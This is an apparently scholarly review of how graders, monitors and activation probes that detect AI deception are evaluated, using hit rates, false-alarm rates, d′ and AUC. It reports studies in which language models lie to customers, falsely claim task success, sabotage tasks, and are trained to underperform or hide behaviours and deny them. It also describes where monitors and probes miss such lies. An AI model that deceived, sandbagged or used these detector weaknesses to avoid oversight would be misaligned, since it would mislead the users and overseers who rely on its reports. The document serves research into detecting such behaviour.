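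An experiment in which reviewers missed perhaps a fifth of the errors would give a clearer answer. If a long account changed only the criterion, the hit rate would rise by a predictable amount along with the false-alarm rate. For example, a reviewer with 80% hits and 39% false alarms has a d′ of 1.12. If its false alarms rose to 60% and its d′ stayed the same, its hits would rise to about 91%. If its hits instead stayed at 80%, its d′ would fall to about 0.59. A researcher could easily tell a hit rate of 80% from one of 91% with a few hundred independent judgments.

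*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) came closer to this design. Its reviewers checked solutions to mathematical problems and caught between 90% and 97% of the faulty ones. For some checks, the model's context included an earlier exchange in which it had audited and repaired a different solution. This made the models more lenient than an unrelated exchange of the same length did. Compared with no earlier exchange, c moved towards acceptance in all 15 combinations of model and wording, and no change in d′ was statistically reliable.

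Mazaheri and Mazaheri don't conclude that d′ stayed the same. When the hit rate and the false-alarm rate come from separate samples, the standard error of a change in d′ is twice that of a change in c. An experiment can therefore detect a shift in criterion but miss an equally large change in sensitivity.

*Represented but misread* (2026) examines how models judge whether texts come from an AI. In the 14 comparisons where no condition had reached its limit, changes meant to affect response bias reliably shifted the criterion in all 14 and d′ in three. A shift in criterion with little change in sensitivity is thus a plausible explanation of Chen and colleagues' results, though their own d′ values can't confirm it.

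Harder errors might also reveal the gullibility that Chen and colleagues did not find. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had language models judge answers to mathematical and factual questions. One comparison used errors in school mathematics that the judges had missed when they saw only the answer. When the judges also saw the reasoning, they caught 72% of these errors if the answers came from a model at an early stage of its training, but 60% if they came from the same model after further training on people's preferences. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training made the reasoning behind wrong answers more convincing. We can't tell from the hit rates alone whether the judges were less sensitive to errors in the later answers or more inclined to accept those answers, right or wrong.

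A model may find a small error as easily as a large one. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether using a particular tool would improve a situation, and graded the evidence for each answer from −3 to 3. The models' answers depended on whether the evidence was positive or negative but hardly on how strong it was. A restaurant slightly over the price limit might therefore be as easy to reject as a very expensive one. Researchers would need to test the errors first and keep those that reviewers sometimes miss.

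### Using the confidence ratings

Every reviewer rated its confidence from 0 to 100, so Chen and colleagues could also use their existing data to plot an ROC curve for each level of account. A strict enough cut-off would bring the hit rate below 100%. If the curves coincided, the accounts would have changed only the criterion, whereas a lower curve for long accounts would mean that reviewers had lost sensitivity.

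This method has overturned a conclusion about human reasoning. Psychologists had long thought that people are less able to tell valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion is believable. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes a study in which the results for believable and unbelievable conclusions, plotted from confidence ratings, fell on a single ROC curve. Believability had changed people's response bias, and the older measure had wrongly registered this as a change in ability.

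An ROC curve would also show whether the variances were unequal, as Cacioli found in all 42 conditions of an experiment on models' confidence in factual answers. If the restaurant reviewers' variances were also unequal, with a slope of 0.6 on the z-score plot, the rise in false alarms from 39% to 60% would lower d′ by about 0.2 even with no loss of ability. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, recommend a related measure, dₐ, which allows the two distributions to have different variances. In their simulations of memory tests, a difference in bias was much less likely to appear as a difference in sensitivity with dₐ than with d′.

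Qwen's confidence ratings may be of little use. They averaged 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one, so a user could not identify its mistakes by looking for low confidence. The corresponding averages for Gemma were 75.6 and 91.3. These figures compare rejections with acceptances, but the ROC curve also depends on how a reviewer's confidence when it rejects flawed work compares with its confidence when it rejects good work.

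### When a detailed account is worth the false alarms

Whether a user should show the reviewer a detailed account depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Chen and colleagues work through an example with 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, and no labels on the evidence.

| | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if both errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No account | 7 | 195 | 202 |
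| Detailed account | 0 | 300 | 300 |

The detailed account prevents seven misses and causes 105 extra false alarms, so it is worth using only if a miss does more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm (105/7 = 15).

The figure of 15 is very uncertain because it is based on the same four misses in 285 judgments. The 95% interval for that miss rate is about 0.4% to 3.6%. If we take the other rates as exact, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 6 to 55. The real uncertainty is larger because the judgments were repeated.

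It also depends on the base rate, as in the earlier formula for the best criterion. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a version of that formula that includes the value of correct decisions as well as the costs of errors. If only 5% of 1,000 recommendations were flawed, the detailed account would prevent 0.7 misses on average and cause about 200 extra false alarms. A miss would have to cost about 285 times as much as a false alarm to justify using the detailed account.

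Labelling the evidence avoids this trade-off. Averaged over the four levels of account, labels would reduce false alarms from about 260 to 150 per 1,000 evenly divided recommendations, and the reviewers in the experiment missed no errors when they had labels.

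## How automated graders of AI deception are checked

A benchmark of AI deception puts a model in situations where it might deceive and reports how often it did. Most benchmarks produce far more answers than people can read, so a second language model grades them. The reported deception rate therefore depends on the grader as well as on the model under test. If a share p of the answers is really deceptive, a grader with hit rate H and false-alarm rate F will produce

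reported rate = p × H + (1 − p) × F.

A grader that needs less evidence to label an answer deceptive will report more deception in the same set of answers than a stricter grader. Researchers usually check a grader by comparing a sample of its labels with people's labels, and many publish only one figure for how well the two agree.

### Getting from agreement to error rates

Asad and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano as their grader. It read each question, the tested model's reasoning and answer, and a note on what an honest or correct answer would be. Students labelled a sample of the same answers, and the researchers compared the grader's labels with the students' majority label. They mainly report an F1 of 0.916 for deceptive answers. F1 is the harmonic mean of the hit rate and the share of flagged answers that are actually deceptive. It doesn't count honest answers that the grader correctly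 left unflagged, so a poor grader can still have a high F1. On this sample, a grader that flagged every answer would have had an F1 of about 0.81.

Fortunately, Asad and colleagues also give the share of each kind of answer that the grader labelled correctly, which was 88.9% for deceptive answers and 88.6% for non-deceptive ones. So H is 0.889 and F is 0.114, which gives

d′ = 1.22 + 1.21 ≈ 2.4

c = −½ (1.22 − 1.21) ≈ 0.

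Measured against the students' judgments, the grader discriminated well and showed no bias toward either verdict. The sample left out answers the students called unclear, which were probably the hardest to judge, so d′ on all answers would probably be lower.

The published rates fit a sample of 153 deceptive and 70 non-deceptive answers, so about 69% were deceptive. Many of the answers in the benchmark itself come from models that deceive much less often, and there the false alarms matter more. Rearranging the formula for the reported rate gives an estimate of the true one:

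p = (reported rate − F) / (H − F).

For the pressure scenarios described earlier, this changes GLM-4.7-Flash's deception rate from 57% to 59% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 11% to 0%. A false-alarm rate of 11% could account for all the deception the grader flagged in GPT-OSS-20B's answers.

But the false-alarm rate probably isn't 11% everywhere. On another set of questions, where models weren't instructed to answer falsely, the grader flagged at most 1% of any model's answers. Those answers usually matched the honest option in the grader's notes, so they were easy to recognize as honest. If F were also 1% in the pressure scenarios, the estimate for GPT-OSS-20B would be about 11%. The true figure could be anywhere between that estimate and the one that assumes F is 11%, and only testing the grader on honest answers from those scenarios would narrow the range.

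### Equal agreement, opposite biases

The next table compares two hypothetical graders on 100 deceptive and 100 honest answers. It includes Cohen's κ (kappa), a common measure that corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two judges would agree if each handed out labels at random, in the same proportions as before.

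| | Suspicious grader | Trusting grader |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers flagged | 98 | 82 |
| Honest answers flagged | 18 | 2 |
| Agreement with the reference labels | 90% | 90% |
| κ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| d′ | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| c | −0.57 | 0.57 |
| Reported rate if 10% of answers are deceptive | 26% | 10% |

Agreement and κ don't distinguish these graders at all, yet one of them would report more than twice as much deception as the other.

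*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces a benchmark called KnownLieBench, in which models play customer-service agents whose employer would profit from denying customers what they are owed. To choose a grader, the researchers had two people label 60 items and settle their disagreements. Five candidate models then graded the same items three times each. The published figures for all five are consistent with a sample of 42 lies and 18 honest items, which lets us calculate the error rates. We calculated d′ and c with the correction that adds half a count, because two of the rates are 0% or 100%.

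| Grader | Agreement | κ | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.0% | 0.88 | 95% | 6% | 3.0 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.8% | 0.82 | 100% | 24% | 2.9 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.7% | 0.81 | 90% | 6% | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 89.4% | 0.77 | 85% | 0% | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 88.9% | 0.72 | 96% | 28% | 2.2 | −0.5 |

GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-Chat have the same d′ but opposite response biases. All of GPT-5.1's errors were false alarms, while all of DeepSeek-Chat's were misses. These figures are rough because there were only 18 honest items, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate runs from about 10% to 47%.

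The researchers chose GPT-5.1 partly because its "false-positive rate" was 9.3%, below their limit of 15%. They define that rate as the share of the grader's lie labels that people rejected, which was 13 of 139 over three rounds. The false-alarm rate is different: it is the share of honest items that the grader labels as lies. GPT-5.1 made those 13 errors in 54 gradings of honest items, so its false-alarm rate was 24%. The 9.3% is low mainly because 70% of the checked items were lies. With the same error rates and 10% lies, people would reject about 68% of the lie labels.

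In KnownLieBench, every model also played an honest version of the task, with no incentive to mislead the customer, and GPT-5.1 found lies in at most 2.1% of those dialogues. So GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate in ordinary conversations must be far below the 24% in the checked sample. The honest items in that sample may have been unusually hard, or the high rate may be partly due to chance. An honest control like this gives a direct estimate of the false-alarm rate without human labels, provided the models really are honest in it.

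κ can also be too pessimistic. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, had two people sort 40 false claims by AI agents into serious and less serious ones. They agreed on 36, or 90%, but κ was only 0.29. Almost all the claims were serious, so chance agreement was already 86%, and κ measures how much of the remaining 14 points the annotators gained. A κ of 0.29 on this sample and a κ of 0.80 on a balanced one can both go with 90% agreement.

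*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents report on work that has gone wrong. Its grader, Claude Fable 5, agreed with people on 97% of 100 randomly chosen cases, each labelled by five volunteers. A grader that never flagged anything would do as well if only 3% of the cases were deceptive, but this one flagged about 38% of cases across the whole benchmark. If the sample had that mix, the three disagreements would imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.5 to 3.8, whichever kind of error they were, while the response bias (c) could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.5. The 97% is therefore good evidence that the grader is sensitive to what people call deception, but little evidence about its bias.

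Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, compared several model-graded measures of deception by how closely each correlated with human judgments. This is a reasonable way to choose a measure, but it can't detect a consistent bias. If a grader rated every statement one point more deceptive than people did, its ratings would still correlate perfectly with theirs. The correlation therefore can't support the paper's estimate that models deceive in 26% of dialogue turns.

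### Graders that need more evidence than others

Asad and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the grader. They gave three other models the same instructions and 600 answers, half of which GPT-5-Nano had flagged. The number of answers each model flagged can be calculated from the published agreement and F1 figures.

| Grader | Answers flagged, of 600 | Also flagged by GPT-5-Nano |
|---|---|---|
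| GPT-5-Nano | 300 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 282 | 236 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 271 | 226 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 151 | 134 |

Gemini flagged about half as many answers as the others. Of the 151 answers it flagged, Luna also flagged 150 and Sonnet flagged 148. We would expect this pattern if the three models ranked the answers in much the same order and Gemini had a higher threshold for flagging them. The κ between Gemini and Luna is only 0.57, but it could not have been higher than 0.58 given how many answers each of them flagged, so nearly all of their disagreement comes from the difference in thresholds.

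GPT-5-Nano and Sonnet disagree in a different way. They flagged similar numbers of answers, 300 and 282, but GPT-5-Nano alone flagged 64 and Sonnet alone flagged 46. Changing the models' thresholds could not remove most of these disagreements, so the two must differ in which answers they rate as more deceptive. Their κ of 0.63 is higher than the κ between Gemini and Luna, even though Gemini and Luna seem to assess the evidence more similarly.

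The choice of grader can change the measured gap between models as well as the overall rate of deception. Gemini flagged 45% of the answers that GPT-5-Nano had flagged and 6% of the rest. If those proportions held in the pressure scenarios, Gemini would flag about 28% of GLM-4.7-Flash's answers as deceptive instead of 57%, and about 10% of GPT-OSS-20B's instead of 11%. The gap between those two models would shrink from 46 points to 18.

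Differences between conditions are safer than absolute rates. If a grader's error rates stay the same in two conditions, then

reported difference = (H − F) × true difference.

When the same grader is used to compare two conditions, its false alarms cancel, and its errors can shrink the difference in deception rates but not reverse it unless the grader is worse than chance. KnownLieBench regraded stored dialogues from three models with four other graders. The reported deception rates moved by 3 to 7 points on average and by as much as 20 points in a single condition, but every grader found more lies when the agent had instructions to lie than when it only had an incentive. This reasoning fails if one condition makes honest answers look more deceptive. For example, an honest agent under heavy pressure might sound evasive, and then the false-alarm rate, F, would rise with the pressure.

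Some of the bias comes from how software handles output it can't read. The KnownLieBench program sometimes couldn't read Claude Haiku 4.5's output, and it counted those dialogues as honest. Leaving those dialogues out brought Haiku's deception rates closer to GPT-5.1's.

The instructions can also set the threshold for finding deception. Asad and colleagues told their graders to answer "none" whenever the evidence did not clearly separate deception from an innocent explanation. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LH-DECEPTION*, had a model audit simulated consulting projects made up of 14 linked tasks. Their instructions asked for a definite verdict even in borderline cases, and the lowest grade of deception included ambiguous cases with a "plausible honest oversight". The instructions also counted outside information as a falsification if the agent did not label it as external. The auditor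 found deception in 21% to 79% of interactions, depending on the model being audited. Comparing these rates with those from a benchmark that gives the model the benefit of the doubt would be unwise.

The auditor also flagged 7.1% more cases when it read the whole history of a project than when it saw only the step after each unexpected event. Xu, Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that some deception only becomes visible over time. They are probably right, since an agent may contradict something it wrote ten steps earlier. But a longer record also gives an auditor that flags too readily more chances to find something odd. We would need to know whether the extra context also increased false alarms on honest projects.

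A broad definition of deception has much the same effect as a low threshold. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which four AI agents choose between rooms and only one of them knows which room is deadly. The paper counts that agent as deceptive if it keeps quiet or goes along with a plan that sends another agent there. By this definition, Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 were both deceptive in every game. Grok withheld in this way in 69% of games, whereas Opus proposed the deadly room to another agent in 90%. If withholding did not count, Grok's rate would fall to about 31% and Opus's would still be at least 90%. The paper reports the categories separately, so readers can apply a narrower definition.

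### When the reference labels are biased

All the values of d′ and c above measure graders against human labels, but the human labellers have their own hit rates and false-alarm rates. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are deceptive, and the labellers are reluctant to accuse. They recognise half of the deceptive answers and wrongly flag 2% of the honest ones, so they label 164 answers deceptive. The table shows how two graders would score against those labels.

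| | Grader that is always right | Grader that copies the labellers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the labels | 84% | 100% |
| Apparent hit rate | 91% | 100% |
| Apparent false-alarm rate | 18% | 0% |
| Reported deception rate (true rate 30%) | 30% | 16% |

The perfect grader would appear to have a d′ of about 2.3 and a bias towards judging statements deceptive. The copying grader would get a perfect score despite missing half of the deception. In less extreme cases, a grader's score still depends partly on whether it makes the same mistakes as the labellers. For example, if both tend to judge confident statements honest, their shared errors will count as correct answers.

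This problem makes the disagreements in DecepEval hard to interpret. Most of them concerned cases where an agent left something out without saying anything false, and the grader was more likely than the volunteers to call this deceptive. Xu, Yu and colleagues describe the grader as more sensitive to subtle deception. That may be right, but a grader with a lower threshold for calling something deceptive would produce the same disagreements.

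Using several labellers reduces random mistakes but does not remove a bias they share, and taking a majority vote can strengthen that bias. If each of five people independently recognises a certain kind of concealment 40% of the time, the majority will recognise it only 32% of the time.

Labellers may also be answering a different question from the grader. Asad and colleagues told the students not to infer intent and to call an answer deceptive if it left the reader with a misleading impression. The grader's instructions required evidence that the model was misleading someone deliberately. Requiring intent should lead to fewer flags, yet GPT-5-Nano flagged nearly as many answers as the students, about 144 compared with 153. Perhaps the answers contained few innocent errors, or perhaps GPT-5-Nano did not apply the requirement very strictly. If it was not strict, Gemini, which flagged far fewer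 answers, might have followed the instructions more closely, even though it would probably agree less well with the students. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that these answers have no true label to settle the matter. They also use GPT-5-Nano's labels to test whether a model's reported belief can reveal deception, so any bias in the labels also affects that test.

Agreement between several AI graders doesn't solve the problem either, because they may share a threshold. In *Four Bridges*, three models from different companies led to the same classification in 346 of 392 games, which shows that the procedure is consistent. Three human annotators also classified the agent in 24 games as honest, deceptive or mixed, and agreed with the procedure 91% of the time. But 73% of all the games counted as deceptive, so a grader that always answered "deceptive" might have agreed with the procedure about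 73% of the time on a similar sample.

### Checking an agent's report against a record

Some claims by AI agents can be checked without asking anybody for an opinion. Sediqin and colleagues studied agents that carried out long professional tasks and finished with a message about the result. The check has three steps:

1. A program searches the final message for a claim of success.
2. The benchmark's own grading code runs again on the files that the agent left behind.
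3. If the agent claimed success and the code shows that the work failed, the claim counts as false. If the code can't run again, the claim stays unconfirmed.

The second step guards against mistakes in the original score. If a benchmark wrongly fails good work, an agent that truthfully reports success will appear to be lying. When Sediqin and colleagues reran the code, they found two to nine recorded passes per model that should have been failures, and one or two recorded failures that should have been passes. When they ran the code five times on the same files, it gave the same verdict each time on all 108 tasks.

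The check was possible on 97 tasks, where it confirmed 17 false claims by Claude Opus 5 and 55 by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Human labels are still used, but only for simpler judgments, such as whether the agent claimed success. This is much easier to judge than whether the agent was deceptive, and two people who read 50 of Sonnet's final messages agreed on 48. Sediqin and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models never exceeded an AUC of 0.65 (a d′ of only about 0.5) at detecting false claims of success. The models tended to classify confidently worded claims as true.

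The check shows that a report was false, but not that it was dishonest, since the agent may have seen its own tests pass and overlooked a requirement. Sediqin and colleagues call any confirmed false claim a "lie" but state that the agent may not have known it was false. They also grade how serious each claim is, which doesn't settle whether the agent knew. A claim is "hard" if there is a concrete defect behind it, such as a missing file, and "soft" otherwise. A typical soft claim is that every check passed when the agent's own numbers were already too low. That agent had evidence against its claim, so a soft claim may sometimes be closer to a lie in the ordinary sense than a hard one.

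To show that an agent lied, researchers also need evidence of what it knew. The simplest way to establish this is to give the agent the fact. For example, DecepEval tests whether an agent claims to have downloaded a file after a tool reports that the file doesn't exist. KnownLieBench goes further and asks the same model, before the conversation and with no incentive to mislead, whether the customer is entitled to a refund or other remedy. Only cases where the model answers correctly count towards the deception rate.

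Even this test covers only the fact the researchers asked about. In a third of the dialogues with an uninstructed lie, the agent told the customer about the remedy at some point, so the false statement may have concerned something else, such as an invented fee or deadline. Excluding those dialogues lowers the average deception rate from 21.9% to 14.7%. A model might also answer correctly beforehand and then make an honest mistake in a long conversation. The low rate in the honest control is evidence that this is rare, at least when the agent has no reason to mislead.

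A record of the facts can't fully replace judgment, because an agent can mislead a customer with true statements or by leaving something out. Code that checks claims against the record will miss this kind of deception, so it tends to have few false alarms but an unknown number of misses. A language model that looks for misleading impressions may catch more deception but also raise more false alarms.

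### What a benchmark should publish

A benchmark should report the grader's hit rate and false-alarm rate separately, with the number of answers used to calculate each. Readers could then correct the deception rate themselves, as in the GPT-OSS-20B example. They also need the base rate of deception in the checked sample, because accuracy, κ, F1 and the share of rejected accusations all change with it. Readers can sometimes work out missing figures from the ones a paper gives, as with KnownLieBench, but a table of the four outcomes would spare them that work.

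The checked sample needs roughly 140 honest answers to estimate a false-alarm rate of about 10% to within five percentage points. Asad and colleagues had about 70, and KnownLieBench had 18. The honest answers should come from the same conditions as the benchmark's results, including honest answers given under pressure, because a grader that correctly labels straightforward answers as honest may still label awkward ones as deceptive. If the benchmark compares models, it should also report error rates for each model, since a grader could be more likely to label answers as deceptive when they are written in one model's style than in another's.

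Researchers should report what definition of deception the human labellers used, whether the labellers saw the model's reasoning, how their judgments were combined into reference labels, and what happened to the unclear cases. Giving the labellers and the grader the same definition would remove one source of confusion. If recorded facts exist for some of the model's answers, researchers can also score the labellers against those facts to find out whether the reference labels are biased toward "deceptive" or "honest".

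Finally, studies should report deception rates from more than one grader. A model's rates under the graders with the lowest and highest thresholds for calling something deceptive would show how much the result depends on the threshold.

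## Detectors that give a score instead of a verdict

A grader that answers yes or no has already applied a threshold. Other detectors output a number and leave the threshold to the user. The number may be a suspicion rating, a model's own estimate that its answer is correct, or the output of a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text) as input. Researchers usually summarise such a detector by its AUC, the chance that a random deceptive statement scores higher than a random honest one. The AUC covers every threshold, so users can't tell from it how many lies they will catch, or how many honest statements they will flag, at the threshold they choose.

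### High AUCs and low hit rates

A detector with a high AUC can still miss most deceptive answers when its false-alarm rate is kept low. If the scores of honest and deceptive answers form two equally wide bell curves, an AUC of 0.92 corresponds to a d′ of 2, and a threshold midway between the curves gives 84% hits and 16% false alarms. A company that monitors millions of answers can't investigate one honest answer in six, so it will raise the threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the same detector catches only 37% of the deceptive answers. If 100 of 10,000 answers are deceptive, it will flag 37 of them along with 99 honest ones.

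At low false-alarm rates, a real detector can catch fewer lies than the bell curves predict. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, trained a probe to detect false reports by AI agents doing everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase. Its AUC was 0.979, for which the bell curves predict about 71% hits at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With the threshold set for that rate, the probe caught 19% of the false reports. It caught 57% at 2% and all of them at 5%.

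These hit rates are uncertain because there were only 37 false reports. The false-alarm rates of 1%, 2% and 5% are per turn, while the hit rates are per run. An average run has 16 turns, and any of them can set off the detector, so the share of honest runs flagged is probably higher. Zhang and colleagues replayed transcripts from Google's Gemini, which wrote the reports, through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and the probe read that second model's activations. The score is therefore more like a listener's suspicion than a measure of what the speaker knew.

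Detectors with similar AUCs can also have very different hit rates at a strict threshold. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on a new set of about 163,000 transcripts and tested them on the sabotage scenarios of SHADE-Arena. Their best probe had an AUC of 0.987, and the best monitor that read only the agent's actions had 0.977. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, with Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, one of the probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor using the model Kimi K3.

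When a detector's AUC is low, a strict threshold catches few deceptive examples. Five deception probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) had AUCs of 0.57 to 0.72 on unfamiliar data. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they caught 2% to 8% of the deceptive examples.

### When the scores shift

Suppose a team sets its threshold midway between the curves on test data, where d′ is 2. It then uses the detector on a new kind of conversation, where honest and deceptive statements both score one standard deviation higher. The table compares this with a case where the curves move closer together instead. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths.

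| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | 84% | 16% | 84% | 0.92 |
| Both curves shift up by 1 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 0.92 |
| Curves move closer (d′ = 1.28), threshold midway | 74% | 26% | 74% | 0.82 |

Balanced accuracy falls by the same amount in both cases, but only the shift is easy to fix. Raising the threshold by 1 would restore the original error rates. To find the new threshold, the team needs only honest statements from the new conversations, because the false-alarm rate doesn't depend on the lies. It needs many of them, since only about ten in 1,000 honest statements should score above a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate. If the curves have moved closer together, no threshold will restore the original error rates, and the team needs a better detector.

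Hollinsworth and colleagues use a method that removes some shifts automatically. They add a question to the conversation, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and run the probe once with the answer "Yes" inserted and once with "No". The final score is the difference between the two scores, so anything about the conversation that raises both equally cancels out.

A threshold set on one kind of data often works badly on another. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) covers detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. When thresholds were set on curated prompts to give a false-alarm rate of 5%, the rate on real users' messages was higher than 5% in 19 of 20 cases.

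Default thresholds can be just as unreliable. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested several probes on wrong answers that a model gave to avoid helping with something harmful. Three of the probes had nearly the same AUC, between 0.62 and 0.64, but at the default threshold they caught 96%, 39% and 0% of the lies. If the scores for lies and for honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUC of 0.64 that catches 96% of the lies would also flag about 89% of the honest answers.

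### Activation probes on unfamiliar lies

Several later papers build on a probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the training data are simple factual statements, each presented once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after one to pretend to be a deceptive person. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. Training leaves out the last five tokens (words or parts of words) of each statement so that the probe can't just learn whether the fact is true. In the original tests, which included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance, the probe's AUCs were above 0.96.

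The original paper also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a mistake in how the published code set that threshold. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, but the code took the 99th percentile of the individual token scores instead of the averages. With the threshold corrected, the hit rate on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73%. The original threshold must therefore have had a false-alarm rate above 1%. If both false-alarm rates are taken to be 1%, the two hit rates imply a d′ of 4.1 and 2.9, even though the probe's scores, and therefore its AUC, were the same.

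The AUC itself falls on other kinds of lies. Natarajan and colleagues trained the same type of probe on the small model Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten sets of deceptive answers. Its AUC averaged 0.69, ranging from 0.98 when the model was instructed to convince the user of something false to 0.37 when it was pressured to contradict facts it had learned. The wording of the two training instructions accounted for 71% of the variation in performance between probes. Choosing the best wording for each set raised the average to 0.80, though the researchers picked these probes after seeing the results. Probes trained on examples from the test set's own source reached at least 0.99 on nine of the ten sets, so the activations did contain the information, but the general probe was detecting the wrong pattern.

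An AUC below 0.5 means that honest answers tend to score higher than lies. In an extreme case from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of several kinds of AI lies, models falsely deny knowing how to do something dangerous. For these lies, Moustafa and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.12 from the original paper and found similar values with their own probes. Reversing the score would make it a good detector, but a user would have to know beforehand to reverse it for these lies and not for others.

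Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors that work on prompted lies also work on lies learned in training. They trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations or underperforming in mathematics, and to deny it when asked. Besides the Goldowsky-Dill probe, they tested a "Did-You-Lie" probe, which reads the activations while the model answers whether it has just lied, and a classifier that uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. They set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses. The last column gives the estimated balanced accuracy of a well-placed threshold on the trained lies, assuming the scores form bell curves of equal width.

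| Detector | AUC, prompted | AUC, trained | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | Possible with a better threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 85% | 52% | 68% |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 81% | 65% | 68% |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 85% | 50% | 59% |

These are medians over different models, so the estimates are rough. Still, the two probes separated trained lies from honest answers equally well, and most of the gap between 52% and 65% comes from the threshold. For the Goldowsky-Dill probe, greater overlap explains a fall from 85% to about 68%, and a badly placed threshold explains the rest.

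That probe may have failed for reasons other than training, because its AUC was only 0.68 even when the researchers merely prompted a model to conceal that it knew the user's gender. The Did-You-Lie probe reached at least 0.90 on the same prompted lies, so its later decline is better evidence that trained lies are harder to detect.

A language model that read the subject's written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 82%. The comparison favours it because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies where the reasoning showed that the subject knew the truth.

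More training data seems to help. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probe on seven of the same kinds of trained model and one new kind. Its AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight, and 0.63 for the worst. But a simpler score, based on how likely the model was to answer "No" rather than "Yes" when asked whether it had been truthful, had the same median AUC as the probe, 0.91, so much of the improvement may come from asking the question. The researchers also set a separate threshold for each model from its own honest answers, so the high hit rates don't show that one threshold would work for all of them.

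### Asking a model what it believes

Asad and colleagues asked models directly how likely their answers were to be correct, which requires no access to the models' activations. The less likely a model said its answer was to be correct, the higher its suspicion score. The AUC was as high as 0.99 when the data included instructed deception, and up to 0.89 for deception that arose without an instruction to answer falsely.

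The 0.99 comes from pooling answers to different prompts. Some prompts asked for false answers and produced mostly deception, while others produced very little. A score could do well on this mixture by reflecting which prompt the model had received. Comparing only answers to the same kind of prompt avoids this, and gives AUCs on two benchmarks of 0.88 and 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.72 and 0.83 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Commitment, the model's rating of how firmly it could defend its answer, was less useful, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen.

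When the models saw their uninstructed answers again in a fresh conversation, they gave the deceptive ones an average belief of 0.16 to 0.56 and the others 0.77 to 0.81, so low belief was not just a reaction to the original prompt. For instructed deception, removing the instruction usually raised belief somewhat, so a threshold chosen in one context may not suit another. The models also reported belief in only ten categories, which allows at most nine useful thresholds, and there may be none with a false-alarm rate near 1%.

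The score failed on a version of Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models mentioned earlier that answer falsely when a message contains a woman's name. Belief, commitment and the probability of the words in the answer all had AUCs between 0.45 and 0.56. But these AUCs measure how well false answers were detected, and the model may believe its false answers.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that this uncertainty affects most tests of such detectors. A model trained to give wrong answers in response to a cue may be doing so by reflex, a model told to play a liar may only be acting, and a prompt meant to make a model lie may change its beliefs instead. Researchers can try to verify what a model believes, but Cooney and colleagues point out that this is itself a kind of lie detection. The lies that pass such a check may be the easier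 ones to detect.

Wrong labels also limit the AUC a detector can reach. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check one part of Liars' Bench, and its labels differed from the benchmark's for 34% of the supposed lies. If all of those answers were honest, a perfect detector would have an AUC of about 0.83.

### Suspicion as a probability

People may read a score between 0 and 1 as the probability of a lie. A score is *calibrated* if that reading is correct. For example, 70% of statements scored 0.7 should be lies. Calibration is separate from sensitivity, because halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged.

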